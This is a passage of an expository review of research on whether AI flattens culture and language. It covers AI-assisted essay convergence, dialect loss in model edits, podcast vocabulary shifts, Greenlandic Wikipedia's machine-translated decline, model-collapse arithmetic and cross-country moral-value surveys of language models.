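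The model always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Participants accepted 12% of the suggestions they saw, but the accepted text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one.

The researchers measured convergence by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of essays on the same topic. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. Essays from the same country also became more alike, so the convergence was not only between countries. The Indian and American essays could have become more similar because both groups moved toward the model's style, rather than because Indians adopted an American one.

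Agarwal and colleagues tested which country's writing moved toward the other's by comparing AI-assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other. The table shows how much the average similarity increased, in standard deviations, compared with pairs in which neither writer had help.

| Essays compared | Increase in similarity |
|---|---|
| Indians with one another, all using AI | 0.26 |
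| Americans with one another, all using AI | 0.33 |
| Indians with Americans, all using AI | 0.44 |
| Indians using AI with Americans not using it | 0.22 |
| Americans using AI with Indians not using it | 0.12 |

AI moved Indian essays toward ordinary American writing more than it moved American essays toward ordinary Indian writing. Some of that difference could come from Indians' heavier use of the suggestions. If the model's style were exactly halfway between the two countries' styles, and people moved toward it in proportion to how much of its text they used, Indians would move about 1.3 times as far as Americans (53% versus 42% of the way). The measured ratio is about 1.8 (0.22 versus 0.12), so on this rough calculation the model's style was somewhat closer to the American one. The researchers didn't report whether the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 was statistically significant.

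They also trained a program to tell whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. Its accuracy was 90.6% on unassisted essays and 83.5% on assisted ones. On the emails, where people had little reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" for every email would have been right 55% of the time. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

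The descriptions of food and festivals changed too. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshiping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshiping cows. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and a time of "happiness and warmth". A participant who wrote about biryani without AI described the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. One who had AI suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices" and aromatic rice.

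Different people wrote these essays, so some of the contrast may come from differences between the writers. The AI-assisted essays also kept some detail. The one on Diwali mentioned oil lamps and fireworks, and the one on biryani named the Hyderabadi version.

There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. No Indian participants chose sushi without AI, and three did with it. Christmas was the favorite festival of 3 out of 24 Indians without AI and 5 out of 36 with it. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54% without AI and 44% with it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

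### What a model removes when it edits

Many people ask a model to improve text they have written. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, use the term "cultural ghosting" for edits that keep a text's meaning but remove expressions typical of the writer's variety of English. In their example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", a normal request in an Indian office, becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly."

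Researchers listed 108 expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. Some are words, such as "prepone" (to move something to an earlier time), and some are grammatical, such as "discuss about". Others express politeness and social position, such as "Kindly" and the Singaporean "lah", which adjusts how forceful a remark sounds. They found 624 uses of these expressions in emails, news and social media posts, then asked five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to make the texts "more professional & grammatically correct".

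The models removed 53% of the expressions. They removed 72% of those that express politeness or social position, 56% of the grammatical ones and 37% of the words. (The paper's main figure is much lower, at 10%, but it is an average over all outputs and apparently counts texts that contained none of the expressions as having lost nothing.)

Changing "discuss about" is a reasonable response to a request for correct grammar, at least by the standards of British or American English. Removing "Kindly" is harder to defend, because it is not an error and in India it conveys respect for rank. Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions reduced the removal rate by 29%. But the researchers inspected the output of one model, Mistral-7B, and found that with this instruction it kept an expression but lost its social meaning in 23% of cases, up from 8%. No speakers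 of these varieties rated the results, and the team didn't test any of the large commercial models.

A much larger study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), analyzed writing style in general across more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. In one part, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. The researchers scored the complexity of each text and measured how widely the scores varied.

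Rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21–50%. Variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text that the paper reports in detail, although one of those drops could be due to chance. It rose by 23% in the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The content mostly stayed the same, with 87% of the similarity scores between original and rewritten texts above 0.95.

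Variance in complexity is an indirect measure of flattening, because essays can become more alike in complexity without becoming more alike in subject, and vice versa. For example, a hundred essays about twenty different festivals could all become essays about Christmas and still vary as much in complexity as before.

Sourati and colleagues also tracked the same measure in texts people posted online since 2018. After ChatGPT's release, variance declined in Reddit stories, abstracts and local American news, though in abstracts it had already been declining at a slower rate. For stories and abstracts, changes in the share of AI-written text helped predict later changes in variance. The result for stories is fragile because the test estimated about 40 coefficients from 63 months of data. The researchers found no such link for news.

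Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's traits. The team trained programs to predict traits such as age, political affiliation and moral values from people's original writing. On rewritten versions, the programs' average score dropped by about six percentage points, and they more often labeled the writers as older, male and Democratic. Because the programs were trained only on original writing, training them on rewritten text might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

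The study reports that rewriting erased several links between word use and traits, but some of these hardly changed. The correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060, enough to make it statistically insignificant. The stronger correlation between valuing purity and using religious words was 0.21 both before and after rewriting.

### Better stories, less variety

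People have good reasons to accept a model's help even if it makes their work more like everyone else's. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) showed this in an early experiment where 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

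Stories by people who could request five ideas from an AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories. They also scored 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how well a story suited its readers and whether it could become a published book. Writers who had done worst on an earlier creativity test improved the most, while those who had done best hardly improved.

The stories by people with access to AI ideas were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.9 points higher with one AI idea, and 0.7 points higher with five, than without AI. These differences are larger than they look, because the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI but the stories as a whole become less varied.

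The score of 0.95 that Sourati and colleagues report indicates less similarity than it appears to. Doshi and Hauser's unaided stories had an average similarity of 0.83 to AI ideas that the writers had never seen. Both teams used OpenAI embeddings, though not necessarily the same ones.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to the experiment's design, in which GPT-4 produced everyone's ideas from the same kind of prompt. The researchers repeated the core of the experiment with deliberately varied ideas, and report that writers can benefit from AI without their stories becoming more alike as a group. This result is encouraging for designers of writing tools, but it is less informative about people who use an assistant with its default settings.

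The size of the effect varies between studies, so an average is more informative than any one experiment. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 measured effects from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety, which publication bias didn't explain. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the same analysis, puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen AI-assisted result would be more typical of its group than an unaided one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

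An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger effect of 0.863, but it included only six measurements. The newer estimate is more reliable and suggests that the loss in a typical experiment is modest. It doesn't show what happens when hundreds of millions of people use a few similar models for years.

The loss of variety was greater when a task already restricted what people could write about than in open-ended tests of creativity. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes the researchers comparing the effect to fixation, a known psychological effect in which seeing an example limits the ideas people have afterward. The researchers also found a small loss outside the laboratory and some signs that it can continue after people stop using AI.

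### Speech without AI

Writers can paste in words they would never say, so AI-assisted text is weak evidence of a change in their own habits. Unscripted speech is better evidence. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched podcasts for words typical of ChatGPT, and a July 2026 version extends the data to April of that year. They identified these words by having GPT models edit human writing and counting which words became more common. "Delve" topped the list, which also included "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous". They used software to exclude scripted episodes, which left 737,083 hours of conversation.

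"Delve" might have become more common even without ChatGPT. To estimate how common it would have become, the researchers used synthetic control. They found a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, whose frequency had closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They assumed that "delve" would have kept following this mix if ChatGPT had not been released. The table shows how far its actual use was above or below that estimate.

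| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early increase is clearest in science and technology, where an increase that large would rarely happen by chance. In sports podcasts, use of "delve" was slightly lower than expected. This pattern is consistent with AI influencing how people speak, because people who talk about science and technology probably encountered ChatGPT's writing earlier and more often than people who talk about sports.

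Words other than "delve" also became more common. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 increased relative to their estimates and 8 decreased. The statistical evidence was strong for 13 of the increases and 2 of the decreases. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no comparable rise, so these words were probably not just continuing an existing trend.

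Podcasters might have learned the words from ChatGPT itself, from articles it had edited, or from one another. To test whether people pick up words just from talking to a chatbot, the researchers had 496 native English speakers play a guessing game in which a chatbot described pictures. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without a chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

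The experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words without noticing, but not that they keep them for more than a few minutes. People adopt a human partner's words to a similar extent, but a popular chatbot can repeat the same word preferences to millions of people rather than a few.

These results are all for English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) looked for similar changes in online news. For each language, Juzek gave a small version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the journalists'. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 of its endings, while the journalists used it in 16 of theirs. The model overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

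Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused words in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with an average increase of 15.1%. Their use rose by 89% in Romanian, 71% in German and 25.5% in English, but fell by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese. Words that the model used about as often as journalists did became 4.5% less common.

Some of this probably reflects changes in which websites the collection covers, and Juzek couldn't correct for that without knowing each sentence's source. The average increase also shrinks to 9.9% with 50 words per language instead of 20. Unlike the podcasts, the news text may include sentences that a model wrote, so the increase doesn't show that journalists changed their own vocabulary. Juzek points out that it also doesn't show that languages are becoming more similar overall.

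### Does culture resist uniformity?

The decline of "delve" supports a more optimistic view, that people notice AI style and react against it. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI making culture and thought more uniform?"; 刘, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, summarizes a *Nature* feature from September 1, 2026 that presents this view. According to the feature, people want to be distinctive, especially when others might mistake their words for a machine's, and they increasingly avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

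The feature also draws on the work of Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento. He argues that globalization has reduced some large-scale measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, but that new small cultures have kept forming. Mor Naaman, who worked on the experiment with Indian and American writers, thinks AI could produce junk or help people express themselves better.

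People seem to avoid some AI words, but "delve" is an ambiguous example. Its use in podcasts began to fall around the time it became famous as a sign of AI writing, which suggests avoidance, but OpenAI's models also changed in that period. When editing text, the newer models use "delve" less than people do, so some speakers may have dropped the word because they were again following the models.

People can avoid only the words they recognize as typical of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have had much less publicity than "delve", and their use in podcasts has stayed high. In the guessing game, 97% of participants had not noticed the chatbot's habit, so they had no reason to resist it.

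Acerbi's point about new cultures is a good reason to doubt that AI will make everyone the same. It is less reassuring about the long tail, because a new online subculture with its own slang adds variety but does not bring back Nettlemas or a dying language. A society could lose most of its old small cultures even if new ones kept the total number the same.

### What a change in vocabulary shows

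Word choice is part of culture, so the podcast results are evidence of a narrow cultural change. They show that models' word preferences can spread to people who are speaking without help, but they don't show that anything became rarer. Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids, so speakers seem to have added "delve" and "showcase" to their vocabulary without giving up much else. Someone who now says "delve into" instead of "look into" may also have the same beliefs and customs as before.

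Changes that remove cultural information are better evidence of flattening than a rise in the use of "delve". When a model replaces "Kindly" with "Please", the reader loses information about the relationship between the writer and the recipient. An essay on Diwali that mentions warmth and family but not Lakshmi has lost its religious content. However, the evidence for these changes comes from text that people wrote or edited with AI, not from what they say or write on their own.

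Some researchers think uniform language will eventually narrow thought. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* reports on an opinion paper by computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California. They argue that uniform language could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt, a claim that vocabulary counts can't test.

刘 describes an experiment in which researchers secretly instructed an autocomplete tool to favor or oppose social media. The tool affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey weeks later. This is stronger evidence of an influence on beliefs than any word count, but the researchers had chosen the model's position. Ordinary suggestions might have weaker effects, or push different users in different directions.

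None of these studies tracked whether people's customs changed. The participant who wrote of "happiness and warmth" presumably kept celebrating Diwali as before. But the essay contains less about the festival than its writer knew, so readers and future models that learn about Diwali from such essays will learn less.

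## Greenlandic Wikipedia and training on machine-made text

An essay on Diwali that leaves out Lakshmi can mislead a later model only if it ends up in the training data. Wikipedia articles usually do, and machine translators have produced much of the text in some of its smaller language editions. The Greenlandic edition is the clearest case, and the results were so bad that Wikipedia's volunteers decided to close it.

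### A Wikipedia almost without Greenlanders

Greenlandic is an Inuit language with roughly 60,000 speakers. It is an official language, and people in Greenland still grow up speaking it, but almost none of them wrote for the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Judah, 2025), a report for MIT Technology Review, describes the edition's decline. When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, became its administrator around 2021, it had some 1,500 articles. People who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of them, and a growing number had pasted in machine translations. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted most of the edition and later asked Wikipedia to close it.

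On September 12, 2025, the Language Committee, the group that decides which languages get an edition, accepted the proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. It explained in its closing statement (*Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, 2025) that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the nonsense came from experimental Greenlandic translation tools and some, more recently, from tools such as Google Translate. The committee thought this nonsense could misrepresent the language. It added that people in Greenland seemed to view the project negatively.

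So AI was not the only cause, and perhaps not the main one. Twenty active Greenlandic writers could have corrected bad translations as they arrived, but the edition had only one active administrator to find and delete them. Machine translation made it very easy to fill an encyclopedia that few speakers were writing or reading.

The committee allowed for the edition to reopen. Any remaining articles were to go to the Wikimedia Incubator, where volunteers develop an edition until it is ready to launch. Closures are rare, and in December 2026 Wikipedia had 348 active editions and 16 closed ones.

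Other small editions seem to have a similar problem. MIT Technology Review audited the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40–60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. These figures come from journalists and editors, not a published study, and the Inuktitut figure includes pages written mostly by people. But even if the volunteers' estimate was twice the true figure, at least a fifth of the articles would be uncorrected machine translations.

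The effect looks far smaller in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which puts the impact of language models at about 1% in certain categories of articles. That figure measures something different from the estimates for small editions, which count pages that contain machine translation. People were pasting machine translation into Wikipedia long before ChatGPT. The 1% figure is reassuring about well-maintained parts of Wikipedia, but it can't be applied to an edition with one active editor.

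Huang and colleagues also simulated adding machine-influenced articles to a test of translation quality. This can raise translators' scores and change their ranking. In a small language, it could hide the original problem, because a translator would get credit for making the same mistakes as the machine-translated "correct" answers.

### Why a small language is exposed

Models rely more on Wikipedia for languages that have little other text online. Judah mentions a 2022 study by German researchers that found Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 languages with few resources.

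The same amount of bad text also does more damage in a small collection. If someone adds 1,000 machine-translated pages to a collection of 2,000 human-written pages, a third of the collection becomes machine-made. In a language with 10 million pages, the same addition would make up 0.01%.

Machine errors are also more regular than human ones. People who write badly make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a large sample. But a machine translator that invents a word for "parliament" may use it on every page that mentions one. If speakers have written about parliament on only a dozen pages, the invented word can easily become the most common one, and the next model will learn it as normal usage.

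Greenlandic is especially difficult for machine translators because its speakers build long words out of many parts, so most word forms are rare. A machine translator can join the wrong parts and still produce something that looks Greenlandic to people who don't know the language, including most Wikipedia editors and most people who build language models.

Judah describes the result as a spiral in which machine translators are trained on Wikipedia, people paste the translators' output into Wikipedia, and the next translators are trained on that. The loop is plausible, and each step does happen. But it is unknown how much worse the loop has made any particular translator, because outsiders can't trace an error from a Wikipedia page into a translator and back again.

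### How rare items vanish

The Greenlandic pages were harmful because they were wrong. Machine-made text can also damage a record through model collapse, even when every sentence is correct. In model collapse, rare items vanish first, mostly for simple arithmetic reasons.

Take a corpus of 1,000 texts, one of which mentions Nettlemas. Suppose a model learns the corpus perfectly, so that each text it writes has a 0.1% chance of mentioning the custom. The model writes 1,000 new texts, and these replace the old ones as training data for the next model. An item with share p is missing from n texts with probability

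(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The next model then has nothing to learn the custom from. Nettlemas can't come back unless a person writes about it again or someone brings in text from a source that still has it.

If Nettlemas survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next. The table shows the approximate probability that it has disappeared after several rounds. The last column is for a model that mentions rare items only half as often as they appear in its training data, as a model might at a low temperature.

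| Rounds of retraining | Lost, faithful model | Lost, model that halves rare items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 2 | 53% | 82% |
| 5 | 73% | 98% |
| 10 | 84% | 99.9% |

The faithful model has no bias against rare items, so it loses them only by chance. On average, it mentions Nettlemas once per 1,000 texts in every round. If 100 customs each started with one mention, about 16 would be left after ten rounds, with around six mentions each. The total would still be about 100, so someone who only counted texts about local customs would notice no decline.

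The risk depends more on the expected number of mentions, n times p, than on the share. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, an item with the same 0.1% share has ten expected mentions, and its chance of vanishing in one round falls to about 1 in 22,000. A custom with equal shares of Greenlandic and English writing is therefore at much greater risk in Greenlandic, which has far fewer texts.

Real models don't simply draw items at random, and they may have learned about a custom from text in another language. But experiments have produced the same kind of decline.

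In the best-known study of training on machine-made text, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text. They had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Given the start of a passage about medieval church building, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, performance declined only slightly.

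### Keeping the human text

The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that developers keep old web text when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of using new machine-made text in each round of training: replacing the earlier data with it, or adding it to all the earlier data. Small language models got steadily worse when the data was replaced but not when it accumulated.

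They also worked out the error for a simple linear model. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times as much as one. With accumulation, the newest batch is only half of the data in the second round, a third in the third, and so on, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks with the square of that fraction:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

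However many rounds there are, the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first.

This is a strong reply to predictions that models will end up producing gibberish, but it is weaker for the long tail, since a rare item can stay in the archive and still become much harder to learn. Suppose that the original 1,000 texts remain and that each round adds 1,000 machine-made ones, none of which mention Nettlemas. After nine rounds, the custom appears in one text out of 10,000. A developer who trains on only 1,000 of them, chosen at random, will miss it about 90% of the time. To avoid this, the developer would need to know which texts were written by humans and deliberately favor them.

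Keeping human text also helps only if there is some. The Greenlandic Wikipedia never had a good human archive for machine text to replace.

### Several models instead of one

An item that one model has lost could survive in another, so a group of different models might keep more than any single model. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025) tested this idea by retraining groups of small models on their pooled output. Over ten rounds, a group of four did best.

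The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token of real text, so lower is better. A single model had the best average only over no more than the first two or three rounds. The group of 16, in which each model began with only about 50,000 tokens, started badly but improved as the rounds went on. The best group size kept growing when the researchers extended one experiment to 20 rounds. Larger models, with 350 million parameters, collapsed more severely alone or in pairs, so bigger groups had a greater advantage.

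The setup makes collapse more likely. The models in the main experiment generated text without randomness, always searching for the most probable continuation, so they would have tended to drop rare material at once. Even in the version with fresh human text, 90% of the data in each round was machine-made. Average perplexity also mostly reflects common words, so it is a poor measure of whether a given rare item survived.

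The models in a group differed only in which random part of the same encyclopedia they were trained on. Commercial models differ in more ways, but their training overlaps, so models from five companies may be equivalent to fewer than five independent models.

For a small language, the experiment's early results matter more than the later ones. Dividing the text among 16 models made all of them worse at first, because none had enough to learn from. English could withstand that initial drop in quality, but a language with a few thousand pages online probably couldn't, so its speakers would do better to pool their text.

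### Are small languages hit first?

In *Position* (May 2026), Jarvis, Klein and colleagues argue that model collapse mainly threatens what they call low-resource communities, which have little text online or little money and computing power to train models. They warn that models will become narrow and less and less able to represent rare languages and views, rather than that they will produce gibberish.

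They argue partly from the arithmetic above. Speakers of small languages and dialects are already in the tail, and a small amount of human text is easily overwhelmed. They also argue that machine-made text increases the amount of data a developer needs. In their theoretical model, cutting errors by a factor of ten takes ten times as much data, for example 10,000 examples instead of 1,000. If 10% of the data is machine-made, it takes 100,000. A large company may be able to find that much more English, but speakers of a small language often can't find that much more text in theirs, and paying people to produce it is expensive. They cite an estimate that, even at conservative wages, the labor behind a model's training data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself.

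They also point out that detectors of machine-made text can be biased against uncommon language, so a filter might discard a real speaker's dialect and keep a fluent machine translation. This is a serious problem for protecting the tail by keeping human text, because detectors may be worst at recognizing the most distinctive human text.

The argument is persuasive about which languages would suffer first, but much less persuasive about how soon or how badly. Jarvis and colleagues rely on theory and on experiments with other data, rather than on observations of a low-resource language declining over several generations of models. They accept that the most dramatic collapses often come from unrealistic experiments that replace all the data, that their cost calculation may be pessimistic, and that real conditions may be better than those in small experiments.

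The gap between countries on BLEnD has also narrowed, when collapse should widen it, though leaked answers may explain part of the narrowing. If collapse is already affecting the places where models do worst, other improvements seem to have outweighed it so far.

### What AI has done for small languages

The Language Secretariat of Greenland wants more language technology. Its *Why is Oqaaserpassualeriffik necessary?* describes languages as competing and advanced language technology as the most effective safeguard against early language death. It attributes this view to linguists in general, which overstates their agreement. In a long tradition of research on language loss, scholars put more weight on whether parents pass a language on to their children and whether people can use it at school and at work.

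*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, October 2026) starts from that tradition in discussing Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. Chang doesn't expect AI to replace parents. But if an assistant works well in the dominant language and badly in Hakka, people who would happily have used Hakka may switch, leaving less Hakka text for the next model. A good Hakka assistant could also cause a problem by steering everyone toward one standard variety. Chang's goal is "mainstreaming without homogenization", meaning that people can use the language for more purposes while its dialects survive and its speakers decide how AI systems use it.

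The paper sets out eight propositions for others to test and does not evaluate any system. The proposition about switching languages would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give bilingual speakers the same task with a better or worse Hakka assistant and count how many switched. The proposition about feedback, that less human writing and more reused machine text gradually reduce the variety of later resources, would take years to test.

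Chang also gives a reason not to rely on search as a shortcut. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2025) found that giving a model search results improved its scores on cultural facts, but people did not find its answers more culturally familiar and judged some of them more stereotypical. A Hakka assistant could therefore look up the right facts about a festival and still describe it in a way that Hakka readers find stereotypical.

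Work on Indian languages is further along. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) surveys decades of it. Researchers have built text collections, tests and language models for many of the languages, and have had some success with grammar that standard methods handle badly. In Kannada, for example, *mane* (house) and *inda* (from) fuse into *maneyinda*, which makes it hard for software to find word boundaries. Software that uses the rules for such fusions divides text more accurately. The same approach might help with Greenlandic, whose long words cause similar trouble.

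These tools mostly serve the formal, written varieties, because most training text is formal. Someone in Bengaluru calls money *duddu*, while someone in Dharwad, in the same state, calls it *rokka*, and a model could be fluent in Kannada without being able to use both words. Developers have also relied heavily on text translated from English. An English speaker says "I own this house", where a Hindi speaker would say "this house is mine". Madva and colleagues think such contrasts reflect different ways of thinking, though this is hard to prove from grammar alone. Still, a model that learned from translations could plausibly write correct Hindi that keeps to English habits and subjects.

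Their remedy, Culture Sensing, is to build models from the knowledge of local communities, including knowledge in forms other than writing. They illustrate it with two use cases but present it as a direction for research, and it has not yet kept any body of knowledge from disappearing.

Krikri's results in Greek are stronger evidence that local training works. But Greek has far more training text than Hakka or Greenlandic, so the same method may not work for those languages.

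### When machine-made text is useful

The most encouraging case among the small Wikipedias is the Nawat edition, which owes little to AI. Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, had 1,135 native speakers in the 2024 census, about a fiftieth as many as Greenlandic. Its Wikipedia spent 16 years in the Incubator, mostly dormant, before it was approved in January 2026. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that a collective of elders, learners and activists revived it through online and in-person workshops, where they coined new words and taught people to edit. It now has more than 1,000 articles. The edition in Inari Sámi, another small Indigenous language, left the Incubator in 2020, according to Wikimedia Norge's *From the incubator to the world* (2020).

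The number of articles doesn't prove that they are good, as the Greenlandic edition's 1,500 showed, and Global Voices spoke to participants rather than independent readers. Not all the contributors are native speakers, and one is a woman in Morocco who learned Nawat in online classes. But she joined a group of speakers who wanted the encyclopedia and could correct her, and the Greenlandic edition had no such group.

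One of the Nawat articles is about Sixta Pérez García, who wrote the first Nawat dictionary. It adds to the long tail because little about her existed online before. A machine translation of an English article on Canada, even with the correct population, would give Greenlanders something to read and a model some grammar to learn, but it would record nothing about Greenland. An edition made up of such translations would reproduce the best-known parts of English-language culture in a smaller language.

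AI could contribute more by working from material that speakers already have. Much Nawat knowledge is oral, which makes it hard to cite on Wikipedia. Fluent speakers could produce new human text sooner by correcting a speech recognizer's rough transcript of an elder's account. The recognizer would need Nawat recordings and transcripts to learn from, so people would still have to make the first ones.

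Any such tool has to produce text no faster than speakers can check it. If it drafts 1,000 articles in a day and a fluent reader needs half an hour for each, checking them takes 500 hours. A large community can share that work, but an administrator working alone can only delete the articles. If every article were also labelled with its dialect, who had checked it, and whether a person or a machine had drafted it, developers could leave unchecked articles out of training data and would have less need for detectors that mistake a rare dialect for an error.

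## Moral judgments across countries and languages

Nobody can correct a model's opinion on divorce the way a Nawat speaker can correct a mistranslated article. People disagree about divorce within countries as well as between them, and models might preserve or flatten that disagreement too. Researchers usually test this by asking models survey questions that people have already answered.

Most of the questions come from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and covers religion, family, politics and morality. Its latest completed round ran from 2017 to 2022. In a typical question, respondents rate how justifiable an action such as divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Some researchers add data from the European Values Study, which includes many of the same questions.

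### Matching the average or the spread

Suppose half of a country's people answer 2 and the other half answer 8. A model that always answers 5 matches the average, although nobody gave that answer. To match the spread, it would have to answer 2 about half the time and 8 the rest of the time.

Averages are especially bad at showing when a model has lost a minority view. If 90% of people answer 3 and 10% answer 9, the average is 3.6, so a model that always answered 3 would be off by only 0.6 points.

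In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) prompted models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write out the replies. Another model labeled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favor with the share in real surveys. In the final version, which covers three model families, they found no consistent link between how well a model handles a language and how closely it matches the values of that language's speakers.

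Language models can match people's average values almost perfectly while differing from each other far less than people do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models dilemmas based on 3,000 Reddit posts. Each possible action reflected one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence, so a model's choices gave a profile of how often it favored each value. The models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of 47 Americans. But the profiles of any two models also correlated at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

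Some of the variation among people is noise, because each person answered only about 107 questions and chose the same action only 69% of the time when a question was repeated. But noise probably doesn't explain nearly opposite profiles. Five of the models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones, and the two groups made almost identical choices. Kan and colleagues, by contrast, found that Western models favored autonomy and Chinese models favored harmony.

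### Thirteen moral questions in 92 countries and territories

A model could also lose the differences between countries. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers chose 13 actions that both surveys ask about, from avoiding a bus fare to abortion. They asked the model about each action ten times in each of about 70 languages, using the surveys' own wording, and averaged its answers. If a country's survey used several languages, they weighted the model's answers to match the survey's mix of languages, so Canada's score is 77% English and 23% French.

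They measured the moral distance between two countries as

d = √[(1/n) Σ (a − b)²],

where a and b are the two countries' average answers to the same question and n is the number of questions. They calculated every distance once from people's answers and once from the model's.

For example, suppose people in one country rate divorce 8 and abortion 7, and people in another rate them 2 and 3. The distance between the countries is 5.1. If the model answers 7 and 6 in the first country's language and 6 and 5 in the second's, the distance between its answers is 1. The model's answers still vary by language, but much less than the countries' ratings do.

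The real data showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o mini's answers varied substantially between languages, but the distances between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries and the rest of the world tended to shrink. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The model's answers were closest to people's in English-speaking and Western European countries.

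| Topic | Actions | GPT-4o mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Civic rules | False benefit claims, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribes | Near-total condemnation, stricter than people in most countries |
| Personal morality | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to the Western range in all languages |
| Social order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside the West |
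| Political violence | Political violence | More accepting than people, and more varied between countries |

Most of the shrinkage came from personal morality. In the paper's main account, the model moved toward the more accepting Western range on these issues. The paper contradicts this at one point by saying that the model was more restrictive than people outside the West. The main account fits better with other research, in which models rate homosexuality as highly justifiable in most languages.

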